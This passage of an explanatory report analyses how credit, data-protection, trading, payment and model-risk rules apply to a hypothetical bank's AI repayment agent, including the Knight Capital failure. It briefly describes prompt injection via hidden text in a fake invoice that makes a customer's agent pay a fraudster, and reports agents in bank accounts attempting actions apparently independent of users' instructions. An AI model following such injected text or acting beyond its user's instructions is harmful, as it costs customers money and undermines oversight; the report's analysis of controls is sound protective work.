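The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. However, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a statement that she did not meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

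The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form when the real one is not listed. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too general a reason.

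Circulars are easy to withdraw, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary, so a lender would owe the same reasons even if neither of the two circulars existed.

If the invented bank operated in the United States, this duty would cover little of the payment agent's work. Regulation B requires reasons for "adverse action", but its definition excludes action on an account in connection with a current default or delinquency on that account. Most of the agent's customers have already missed a payment, so the bank could refer them to collections without giving reasons under Regulation B. But if a customer who is up to date but expects trouble applies for a new loan to spread her debts, and the agent turns her down, the bank owes her the reasons.

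### Can the bank give the true reasons?

Both the European and the American rules require firms to give the actual reasons for a decision. A reason that the language model generates afterwards may not be one of them, because it only has to fit the file, just as a model playing 20 questions can name any object that fits its earlier answers.

The bank can explain the affordability score much better. The customer with two missed payments and £300 left over each month has an estimated 50% chance of failing to keep up the plan. If the bank rejects any plan with a chance above 40%, it can calculate from the formula that she would have passed with about £503 left over, or with one missed payment instead of two. These statements are exact, and they are the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. They also help her find errors. If the letter gives her monthly surplus as £300 and she knows it is £600,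 she can challenge the result straight away.

There is no such formula for the language model's own choices, but the bank can approximate one by changing a fact and rerunning the case. Suppose the agent offers a six-month plan in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 60 of 100 after staff delete the customer's sentence about her illness. The illness clearly influences what the agent tends to do with this file, but the bank still can't tell whether it made the difference in the run that produced the actual decision. The result would also be awkward for the bank because it is good evidence that the decision rests partly on health data.

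Since the supplier may retire the model before the customer asks, the bank could run the comparison on the day of each serious decision and file the results. It could also redesign the process so that the agent only collects facts, while the score and a published rule determine the plan. The bank could then state the true reasons for the choice, provided it also checks the facts the agent collected, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

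### California's rules

California regulates automated decision-making technology under its general privacy law. The state approved the rules in September 2025 and gave firms already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a firm uses a system to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Firms must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about how the system reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the firm lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

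These rules do not cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the outcome. This is close to the ICO's test, and approving the output with a quick click would fail both. The definition of financial services expressly includes instalment payment plans, so the rules seem to cover the payment agent's main task.

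These rules mostly don't apply to banks, however. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes banks' information about people who borrow for personal or household purposes. The rules could still apply when a bank uses a system to choose job applicants. They could also protect a sole trader with a business loan, because the federal law doesn't cover business borrowing. A household borrower in difficulty, who probably needs the protection more, would have none of these rights against the payment agent.

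### Harms outside the rules

An agent can harm a customer without refusing her anything. Suppose it asks her for a payslip, then for a clearer copy, and each time schedules the next look at her case for 30 days later. After two rounds she has 60 more days of arrears, two more late fees and two more missed payments on her credit record. No single step had a significant effect, and the bank's records contain no decision that she could contest. Broad readings of the law help her. The ICO's draft treats as a decision any analysed outcome that may influence what happens next. Under SCHUFA, a preparatory step can be the decision if the result depends heavily on it. But SCHUFA concerned a single, identifiable score. A delay built up from many small choices has no equivalent, so she would need a court to treat the whole series as one decision.

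Some harmful actions involve no decision about the person. If the agent sends a letter about a customer's arrears to her old address, her former partner may open it. The agent has not evaluated her, so even on a generous reading of "decision" she has no right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR or its British replacement. Article 5 requires firms to keep personal data accurate and secure, and she may be able to claim compensation, but those duties don't require anyone to check the letter before it goes out.

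Decisions about one person also affect others. A repayment plan that takes £200 a month from a household affects the customer's partner and children, and if the plan fails, the bank may pursue the friend who guaranteed the loan. Article 22 protects people if the firm processes their data and the decision affects them. The guarantor might qualify, because the bank holds data about him and the outcome can cost him money, but the children almost certainly do not.

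Companies have no rights under Article 22 because the GDPR protects only natural persons. If an AI agent refers a bakery's loan to collections, the baker can contest the decision if she trades in her own name, but not if the bakery is a limited company. In that case, the owner may still have a claim if she personally guaranteed the loan and the bank scored her as well. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is broader on this point because it covers business credit, though larger businesses have to ask for the reasons for an adverse decision.

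The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision generally help only after the decision has taken effect. In Britain, the bank can refer a customer to collections on Monday, tell her on Wednesday that she may object, and reverse the referral three weeks later, after a debt collector has called. She also has to object, which people in financial trouble may not manage to do. If the agent makes an error in 770 cases a month and one in ten of those customers complains, 693 errors a month go uncorrected.

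Under SCHUFA, the prohibition in Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies without anyone having to invoke it, so an EU regulator can stop an unlawful system before any customer complains. The GDPR also requires a firm to assess the risks in advance when it plans to evaluate people systematically and take significant decisions on that basis. Britain has kept the requirement to assess risks but dropped the general prohibition, and its courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it. If a British customer's case involves no health or other special category data, her protection under the law on automated decisions therefore depends mainly on her noticing an error and asking the bank to correct it.

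## Rules for trading algorithms and payments

A right to contest a decision mostly helps after the harm is done. Trading algorithms can send thousands of orders in the time it takes to read a complaint, so regulators require firms to block bad orders before they reach the market. These controls are among the strictest in finance for fast-acting software, and a bank might hope to copy them for an AI agent.

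### Controls on algorithmic trading in the EU

The European Commission set out the detailed duties in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Before an investment firm uses a trading algorithm or substantially updates one, it must test the algorithm away from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working when markets are under stress. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities, the size and number of orders, the positions the algorithm can build up and the number of trading venues.

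Once the algorithm is live, every order goes through automatic checks known as pre-trade controls:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes block unusually large orders.
- Message limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles switch a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on.

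The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after an event. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". The firm can do this only if it knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

Once a year the firm assesses and validates its algorithms and controls, and tests whether its systems can handle twice their highest volume of the previous six months. Internal auditors check the resulting report and senior managers approve it. Banks validate their other models in a similar way, though US guidance on model validation does not cover generative and agentic AI.

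The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained how it interprets these duties in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override or avoid by splitting an order into smaller ones. When an algorithm splits a large "parent" order into "child" orders, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total as well as each child order, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

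According to ESMA, trading remains algorithmic even if a person approves every order, because an algorithm still chose the price, quantity or timing. Under data protection law, by contrast, a genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22. The trading approach seems safer for agents because the automatic limits still apply if the reviewer misses an error.

The rules also apply regardless of what kind of software produced the order. ESMA notes that some firms use generative AI to produce signals that conventional algorithms then act on, and it asks firms to allow for this when they set their limits. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

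But limits on size or price do not take into account why an algorithm is trading. If the chatbot from the training room were connected to the bank's order system and bought 10,000 shares on a confidential tip, the order could pass every pre-trade control. Britain has its own version of RTS 6, and the law firm CMS (2026) reports that the FCA reviewed a sample of trading firms there and found that most understood their duties well but that compliance varied significantly.

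### The US Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

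The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The American rule is less prescriptive than RTS 6 and lets brokers choose their own thresholds, as long as the controls are "reasonably designed". FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists common failings in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set limits too high for their type of business, and some let an exchange set the limits for them. Others lack an adequate procedure for making sure temporary increases end, so their limits can drift upwards, much as an agent's permissions do.

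### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how an old piece of code cost Knight over $460 million in one morning. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
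- **2005:** Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
- **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician missed one of eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.
- **1 August, about 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
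- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. The eighth server started sending child orders for each customer order and did not stop when the order was complete.

Over about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it did not own the shares it sold. It lost more than $10 million per minute. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

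The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind because of the number of trades. To try to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

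Knight needed an automatic limit on the total size of its orders, or a check that compared the orders leaving the system with those coming in. A cap on the size of each order would probably not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

The case strongly supports hard limits but also shows that a legal duty to have them is not enough. The Market Access Rule already applied, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

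### Would the same controls work on the payment agent?

Trading controls work well because an algorithm can do only a few things, software can check each against a limit, the firm can stop trading quickly, and every order goes to a known venue. The payment agent only partly meets these conditions.

An order consists of a few fields, such as the security, price and quantity. The agent's tools for suspending fees and referring debts are similarly simple, so the scaffold can check each call. A letter is harder to check because it is free text and can contain a promise, a threat or a mistake that isn't captured in any field.

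| Action | What software can limit | What the bank can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend fees | The sum for each customer and in total | Most of it, by charging the fees again |
| Set up a repayment plan | The estimated chance that it will fail | The terms, but not the bills she left unpaid to keep up with it |
| Refer a debt to collections | The number of referrals a day | The referral, but not the collector's calls |
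| Send a letter | The number for each customer | Nothing, once she has read it |

The bank would need limits on totals as well as on single actions, because a cap of £50 on each customer's suspended fees still allows £500,000 across 10,000 cases. It could also use a throttle to catch a fault like Knight's. For example, if the agent normally proposes 50 referrals a month, the bank could disable the referral tool after ten in one day.

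A check on the total number of referrals would not catch an ordinary mistake. At the agent's usual error rate, about four of the 50 referrals are wrong, but the total looks normal. A cap on the estimated chance of failure relies on the agent to enter the customer's monthly surplus, and a wrong figure can get an unaffordable plan past the cap. A price collar is harder to get around this way if the firm takes the reference price from the market. The bank could similarly have the scaffold take the surplus figure directly from the customer's accounts.

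Even in trading, a fast stop cancels only unfilled orders. Knight had to keep the trades it had already made, but it could at least sell the shares and measure its loss in dollars. The payment bank could switch off its agent just as quickly, but it would usually find the fault much later. Knight's position was visible within minutes, whereas an unaffordable payment plan may look fine until the customer misses a payment a month later, and by then the agent may have handled another 10,000 cases.

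The bank could create something like an unexecuted order by holding letters and referrals overnight. On a typical working day, staff could then still cancel about 450 letters. This would contain a sudden failure if someone noticed it the same day, but it would delay every customer by a day.

Switching the agent off also harms customers who need their fees suspended, because they have to wait. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. The equivalent for the bank is having enough employees ready to take over the cases.

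The agent has no equivalent of a trading venue either. An exchange publishes prices, keeps its own record of each trade and can halt trading if prices move too far. Nobody outside the bank checks a repayment plan before it reaches the customer, and there is no market price to show whether the plan is fair. The bank may not learn that a letter went to an old address until someone complains.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

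A payment also has only a few fields, which makes payments look easier to control. But if a payment goes wrong, the first legal question is whether the account holder authorised it.

If a customer did not authorise a payment, her bank usually bears most of the loss. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require the bank to refund her by the end of the next business day. In the United States, Regulation E limits her loss to $50 if she reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft. If she did authorise the payment, she normally bears the loss, even if she typed the wrong account number. In Britain, however, payment firms must reimburse many victims of fraudsters who trick them into sending money, up to £85,000.

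Suppose a customer gives her own AI agent her bank login and asks it to pay a plumber's £600 invoice. The agent pays another firm with a similar name instead. She never chose this payee, but the bank received a valid instruction sent using her login.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. An AI agent is not a person, so the rule does not clearly cover it, but the customer probably bears the loss anyway. If the agent is only a tool, she arguably made the payment herself, and if the company running the agent made it, she had given that company her login. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) likewise reports that transactions made with shared credentials "cannot be deemed unauthorized". The customer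 could still ask the firm that received the money to return it, or make a claim against the agent's supplier.

In Britain, the test is whether the customer consented to the payment. If she consented to paying her plumber, it is unclear whether that consent covers whichever payee her AI agent picked. The bank would argue that by giving the agent her login, she agreed to every instruction it sent.

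Fraud makes the question harder. A fraudster could hide text in a fake invoice that leads a customer's agent to pay him, which is a form of prompt injection. Britain's reimbursement rules cover consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, but here he has manipulated the customer's software and she has seen nothing. If a thief instead steals her login from the agent's supplier and uses it himself, the payment looks unauthorised in the ordinary sense. A British bank might still refuse a refund, arguing that she was grossly negligent in sharing the login. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

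### American banks shut out customers' agents

In October 2026 several large American banks announced or confirmed that they were keeping customers' AI agents out of accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain firms read-only access to their data. Bank of America said its restrictions would last until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block outside agents.

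On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of the agents had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions. An Axios reporter told CBS News, though, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that customers were often just giving an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms.

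The evidence of agents acting on their own comes from unnamed sources, and public accounts give little detail. Dunya News, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents but has seen no rogue ones. The chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, who gets a daily count of blocked agents, said there were not many.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. As Albu notes, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost banks money. The liability problem is still real, and a bank could have both reasons.

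High fees for access to customers' data could push agents' suppliers back to shared passwords, which give the bank the least control. In August the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was moving ahead with a plan to let banks charge other companies for this access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the plan's details.

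British and EU banks have less freedom to refuse access. A licensed payment firm can start a payment from a customer's account with her consent, and the bank needs a justified reason, such as suspected fraud, to block the firm. The customer usually has to approve the payment herself, which protects her but removes much of the agent's autonomy.

The EU's trading rules offer an alternative to a ban. A broker that lets clients send orders through its connection must check their systems beforehand and give each client an identification code. Under RTS 6, every order must also stay within limits that only the broker can change, and the broker must be able to cut a client off.

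A bank could likewise issue an agent its own credentials, with lower limits than the customer has. It cannot do that while the agent uses her password, because it is then hard for the bank to tell the two apart. The bank could also vet the companies that supply the most popular agents, though it could not inspect every household's software. With a limit of £200 on payments to new payees, the £600 payment to the wrong plumber would have waited for her approval. A wrong payment of £150 would still have gone through, and the bank, the customer and the agent's supplier would still have to settle who pays for it.

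## Model risk management and the exclusion of generative and agentic AI

A £200 limit stops a £600 payment regardless of why the software proposed it. Banks also have a slower control called model risk management, a routine for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. It is the closest thing banks have to a standard way of deciding whether to trust software, so a bank with a new AI agent might well start there. Since April 2026, however, the American guidance on model risk management has excluded generative and agentic AI.

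### The routine, applied to a score

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the current American version. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model, for example when a bank bases a bad decision on its output. The routine suits models like the invented bank's affordability score.

The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The entry for the score would list its owner, purpose and inputs, and the systems that use its output. The bank also judges how material each model is, based on the model's purpose and how much its output matters to the business. A score that influences 10,000 repayment plans a month is clearly material. For an immaterial model, such as one that predicts lunch sales in the staff canteen, the bank may do little more than keep it in the inventory and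 check occasionally that it isn't being used for something more important.

Developers first state the model's purpose clearly, because it determines which data and tests make sense. They might fit the score to repayment records from 2022 to 2024, then test it on customers whose records they had left out and on records from 2025. The 2025 test is harder because the economy may have changed since the earlier period.

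Validators then examine the design and the results. They might question why the score ignores how much a customer's income varies from month to month. They also compare estimates with outcomes. If the score gives each of 400 customers a 50% chance of failing, about 200 should fail, and chance alone would rarely move that number outside 180 to 220. A count of 260 would mean something is wrong. Validators normally finish this work before the model is first used, but a bank that needs a model urgently can use it before then if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

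Independent scrutiny, which regulators call "effective challenge", applies at all these stages. It requires people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the score on time lacks independence. A junior analyst may have expertise and independence but lack standing, so managers ignore her findings.

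Once the score is in use, staff keep comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. If a factory closure makes the estimates too optimistic, the bank might temporarily add a fixed amount to each one (bankers call this an overlay) and rebuild the score later.

American banks learned this routine from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes how detailed the guidance was. Banks had to review each model at least once a year, and the board or its delegates had to approve the policies annually. The regulators also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but it linked many of its provisions to "supervisory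 expectations", so banks could not be sure what would happen if they departed from it.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the routine but drops much of the detail, including the annual review. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The definition of a model is narrower too. SR 26-2 applies to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The word "complex" is new. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories.

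The agencies also said banks don't have to follow the guidance. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

The agencies mention generative and agentic AI only in footnote 3, where they describe these models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the scope of the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that such systems remain subject to general risk management expectations. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out the hard questions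 about agentic AI by themselves.

Without the footnote, banks could have argued about whether a language model fits the definition. The model computes quantitative estimates, the probabilities of the next token, but the bank uses the resulting letter or tool call and never looks at the probabilities.

The exclusion may not last. The OCC's notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also withdrew several older documents, among them a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

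### The score is covered and the agent is not

If the invented bank were American and large enough, SR 26-2 would divide its software like this:

| Software | Does SR 26-2 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability score | Yes | It uses statistics to produce a quantitative estimate. |
| Warning-letter script | No | It follows a fixed rule. |
| Language model | No | It is generative AI. |
| Payment agent as a whole | No | It is agentic AI. |

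The bank would have a weak case for arguing that a formula with two inputs is too simple to count as "complex", because the weights come from a statistical analysis of past borrowers and the result affects thousands of people.

The guidance covers only part of each case. When the agent calls the score at step 4, it uses a model that the bank has listed, validated and monitored. The guidance does not apply when the agent assesses the customer's circumstances at step 3 or chooses a plan at step 5. Validators could therefore approve the score without examining the agent that entered a monthly surplus of £800 when the accounts showed £300.

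A careful validator of the score would still ask where the £800 came from, because under SR 26-2 the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, and even a sound model carries high risk if people misapply it.

She should also ask how often the agent calls the score. The Federal Reserve says that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and an agent can create a new use without anyone noticing. Suppose the score wrongly passes 5% of unaffordable plans. The bank accepted that error rate when employees tested one plan per customer, but an agent trying to close a case may test six. If all six were unaffordable and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Errors for the same customer are probably related, which would put the true figure between 5% and 26%, but the bank can't tell where from the original validation.

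Ordinary monitoring of the score could eventually expose the agent's mistakes, because customers would default more often than the score predicted. But customers would have to miss payments first, and a weakening economy would produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, the bank would have to compare the figures the agent entered with the customers' accounts, which it could do on the first day.

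SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so the bank has no formal duty to follow it for either the score or the agent. The exclusion mainly leaves the bank without a shared method for testing the agent. For the score, it can hire validators who have tested dozens of credit scores and know what a good result looks like. For an agent, two banks could run quite different tests and each report that its controls are adequate.

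### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC has since given its bank examiners a more specific framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November. Despite its name, it covers the AI that banks already use. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of autumn 2026, and the OCC defines it as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC says that it prepared the document with the help of such a system and that a human reviewed and approved it.

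The April guidance still applies to conventional models, so the framework is mostly relevant to generative and agentic AI. The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Repayment plans and fee suspensions, but no investment advice |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A family on a plan it cannot afford |
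| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A cap on fee suspensions, and an employee's approval of referrals |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The payment team and a named executive |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure, recovers and keeps working | Employees who can take over the cases |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Test results, records and audits |

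The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying them by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much power to act the bank has given the system. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

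This differs from SR 26-2, under which complexity adds to a model's inherent risk and a purely rule-based system is not a model. The OCC's approach fits the payment agent better. If the bank also used the same language model to draft meeting minutes, the two systems would be equally sophisticated, but only the payment agent could send a customer to collections.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives a fuller list of factors. They include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how far the system's permissions reach and which other systems depend on it. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change.

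According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also borrows from model risk management. Some of its principles may be useful for agents, but a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of the work to systems that change quickly, give variable answers or depend on a supplier's updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The part on resilience covers outside agents that reach the bank through its customer channels, the problem that led several American banks to block them in October.

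The OCC deliberately uses the word "may" throughout the framework and sets no expectations for banks in it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the payment agent sends a wrong letter, that is an operational or compliance risk, and AI is one of its causes.

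A sensible bank will read the document as a list of questions that an examiner may ask. But an examiner would find it hard to criticise a bank merely for having no good answer. She would have to show that the bank had broken a law or run its business in an unsafe or unsound way, which may be difficult if the agent has not yet caused visible harm.

### The Bank of England's wider definition

Britain took a different approach, though the steps are much the same as in the American routine. In May 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for model risk management in supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

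The main difference is the definition of a model. SS1/23 defines it as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, which may be qualitative. A language model is a quantitative method, and a letter or a choice of repayment plan is qualitative output. On a plain reading, SS1/23 therefore covers the model inside the payment agent. It also asks banks to consider applying parts of the routine to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

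SS1/23 is not binding either, but it sets out what the regulator expects, including that banks make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so many smaller lenders fall outside it.

The British guidance, however, predates banks' use of agents that can take actions. A British bank that enters the payment agent in its inventory must still work out how to validate a chain of tool calls. An American bank can draw on the OCC's questions to examiners for this, but nobody expects it to. The British position seems safer for customers, because a bank that has to validate something must at least examine it.

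### Adapting the routine to agents

The inventory is probably the easiest step to extend. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the Spanish banking group Santander's AI Lab, proposes a registry that records each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, underlying model and place of use. A second record lists what each agent may do with each tool and type of data, and a third maps which agents share models, tools, memory or data, or hand work to each other. A bank could use the map to see that an update to one language model will affect both its payment agent and its complaints agent.

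Setting the tier is harder. The Santander researchers describe five levels of autonomy, ranging from a person reviewing every output to people only auditing the agent afterwards. They treat this scale as a simplification and recommend a fuller profile that includes whether actions are reversible, how much is at stake and how quickly a person could intervene.

The researchers also warn against letting low scores cancel out high ones. Suppose the bank rates an agent from 1 to 5 on four dimensions and gives it 2 for autonomy, 2 for data sensitivity, 1 for the range of its decisions and 5 for irreversible actions. The average is a moderate 2.5, but if the agent scored 5 because it can refer people to collections, it belongs in a high tier whatever its other scores are. The researchers would therefore treat irreversible actions, access to payments and effects on customers as separate barriers.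 An agent would need formal human approval and fresh evidence to move to a higher level of autonomy, and a violation could lead to an immediate downgrade.

Two economists in the Federal Reserve system, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from the arithmetic of lending. A bank calculates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share it would lose and the amount outstanding. For a £10,000 loan with a 4% chance of default and a 60% loss, that is £240. Their version for agents is:

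expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the damage spreads. Suppose the payment agent handles 10,000 cases a month and wrongly charges a £20 fee in 1% of them. The expected harm is £2,000 a month. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each month that a faulty update makes it charge the fee in every case. The expected harm from that is 0.001 × £20 × 10,000, or £200 a month. A tier based on expected harm would give the faulty update a tenth of the weight of the routine errors, although the update would take £200,000 from customers in a single month if it happened.

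Nagaraj and Lee therefore also set a limit on extreme outcomes. They prove that if an action is irreversible, only prevention can satisfy this limit, not detection or repair. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action, which is reasonable for a letter the agent sends by itself but wrong for a referral that waits for an employee's approval. They also argue that agents have no equivalent of the capital a bank sets aside against bad loans. In their version of the routine, the bank instead works out which combinations of controls are acceptable. The paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and it does not represent the Federal Reserve's views.

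Monitoring also needs a new measure, because an agent produces no single estimate to compare with the outcome. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose one based on regret, the loss from acting on an estimated cost instead of the true one. It uses only a record of decisions and their costs, so a bank could apply it to a supplier's model that the bank cannot inspect.

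Suppose 40% of proposed plans would cost the bank £100 each and the other 60% would save it £50 each. The average plan costs £10, so a bank that knew only the average would refuse them all and save nothing. A bank that knew the true cost of each plan would accept only the good ones and save an average of £30 per proposal. The regret is the difference between the two, £30. Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together, and the covariance between the plans' costs and the informed bank's decisions has a magnitude of 36. Aldridge and Krawciw show that this magnitude is never smaller than the regret, and that for some simple decision rules it is exactly twice as large. A bank would record the covariance at validation and investigate if it later changed.

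They demonstrate the method on synthetic data for trading and fraud detection. It would work less well for repayment plans, because the true cost of a plan may take months to appear.

### How many firms have a working process

The evidence on this is thin. Aldridge and Krawciw polled finance professionals on LinkedIn in May 2026, and 88% reported having no operational governance framework for agentic AI. The respondents chose to take part, and several may work for the same firm. Aldridge and Krawciw think the true gap is probably wider, because people who answer such polls tend to pay more attention to AI than their colleagues. It could also be narrower, if people unhappy with their firm's controls were more likely to answer.

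The other figure comes from public filings. Of 100 of the largest American money managers, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those 75 (32%) disclosed a formal governance policy for it. This figure is more useful than the poll because it is based on real firms' documents. But a firm may have an undisclosed policy, and a written policy may have little effect on what an agent does. The filings also cover all kinds of AI, and money managers are not banks. Both figures suggest that many firms lack a working process for agents, but neither supports a reliable estimate of how many.

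### When every part passes and the whole fails

A bank could validate each of its agents perfectly and still be surprised by their combined effect. This concern predates agents: under SR 26-2, sound practice includes assessing model risk in aggregate, because models feed into each other and may depend on the same data or assumptions. The footnote excludes agents from that assessment too, although they are more likely than most models to come from the same supplier.

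One faulty update can make every agent on a shared model fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee prove that spreading the work over more agents cannot reduce this risk below a certain level. They conclude that regulators should limit how much the financial system depends on any single model, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk.

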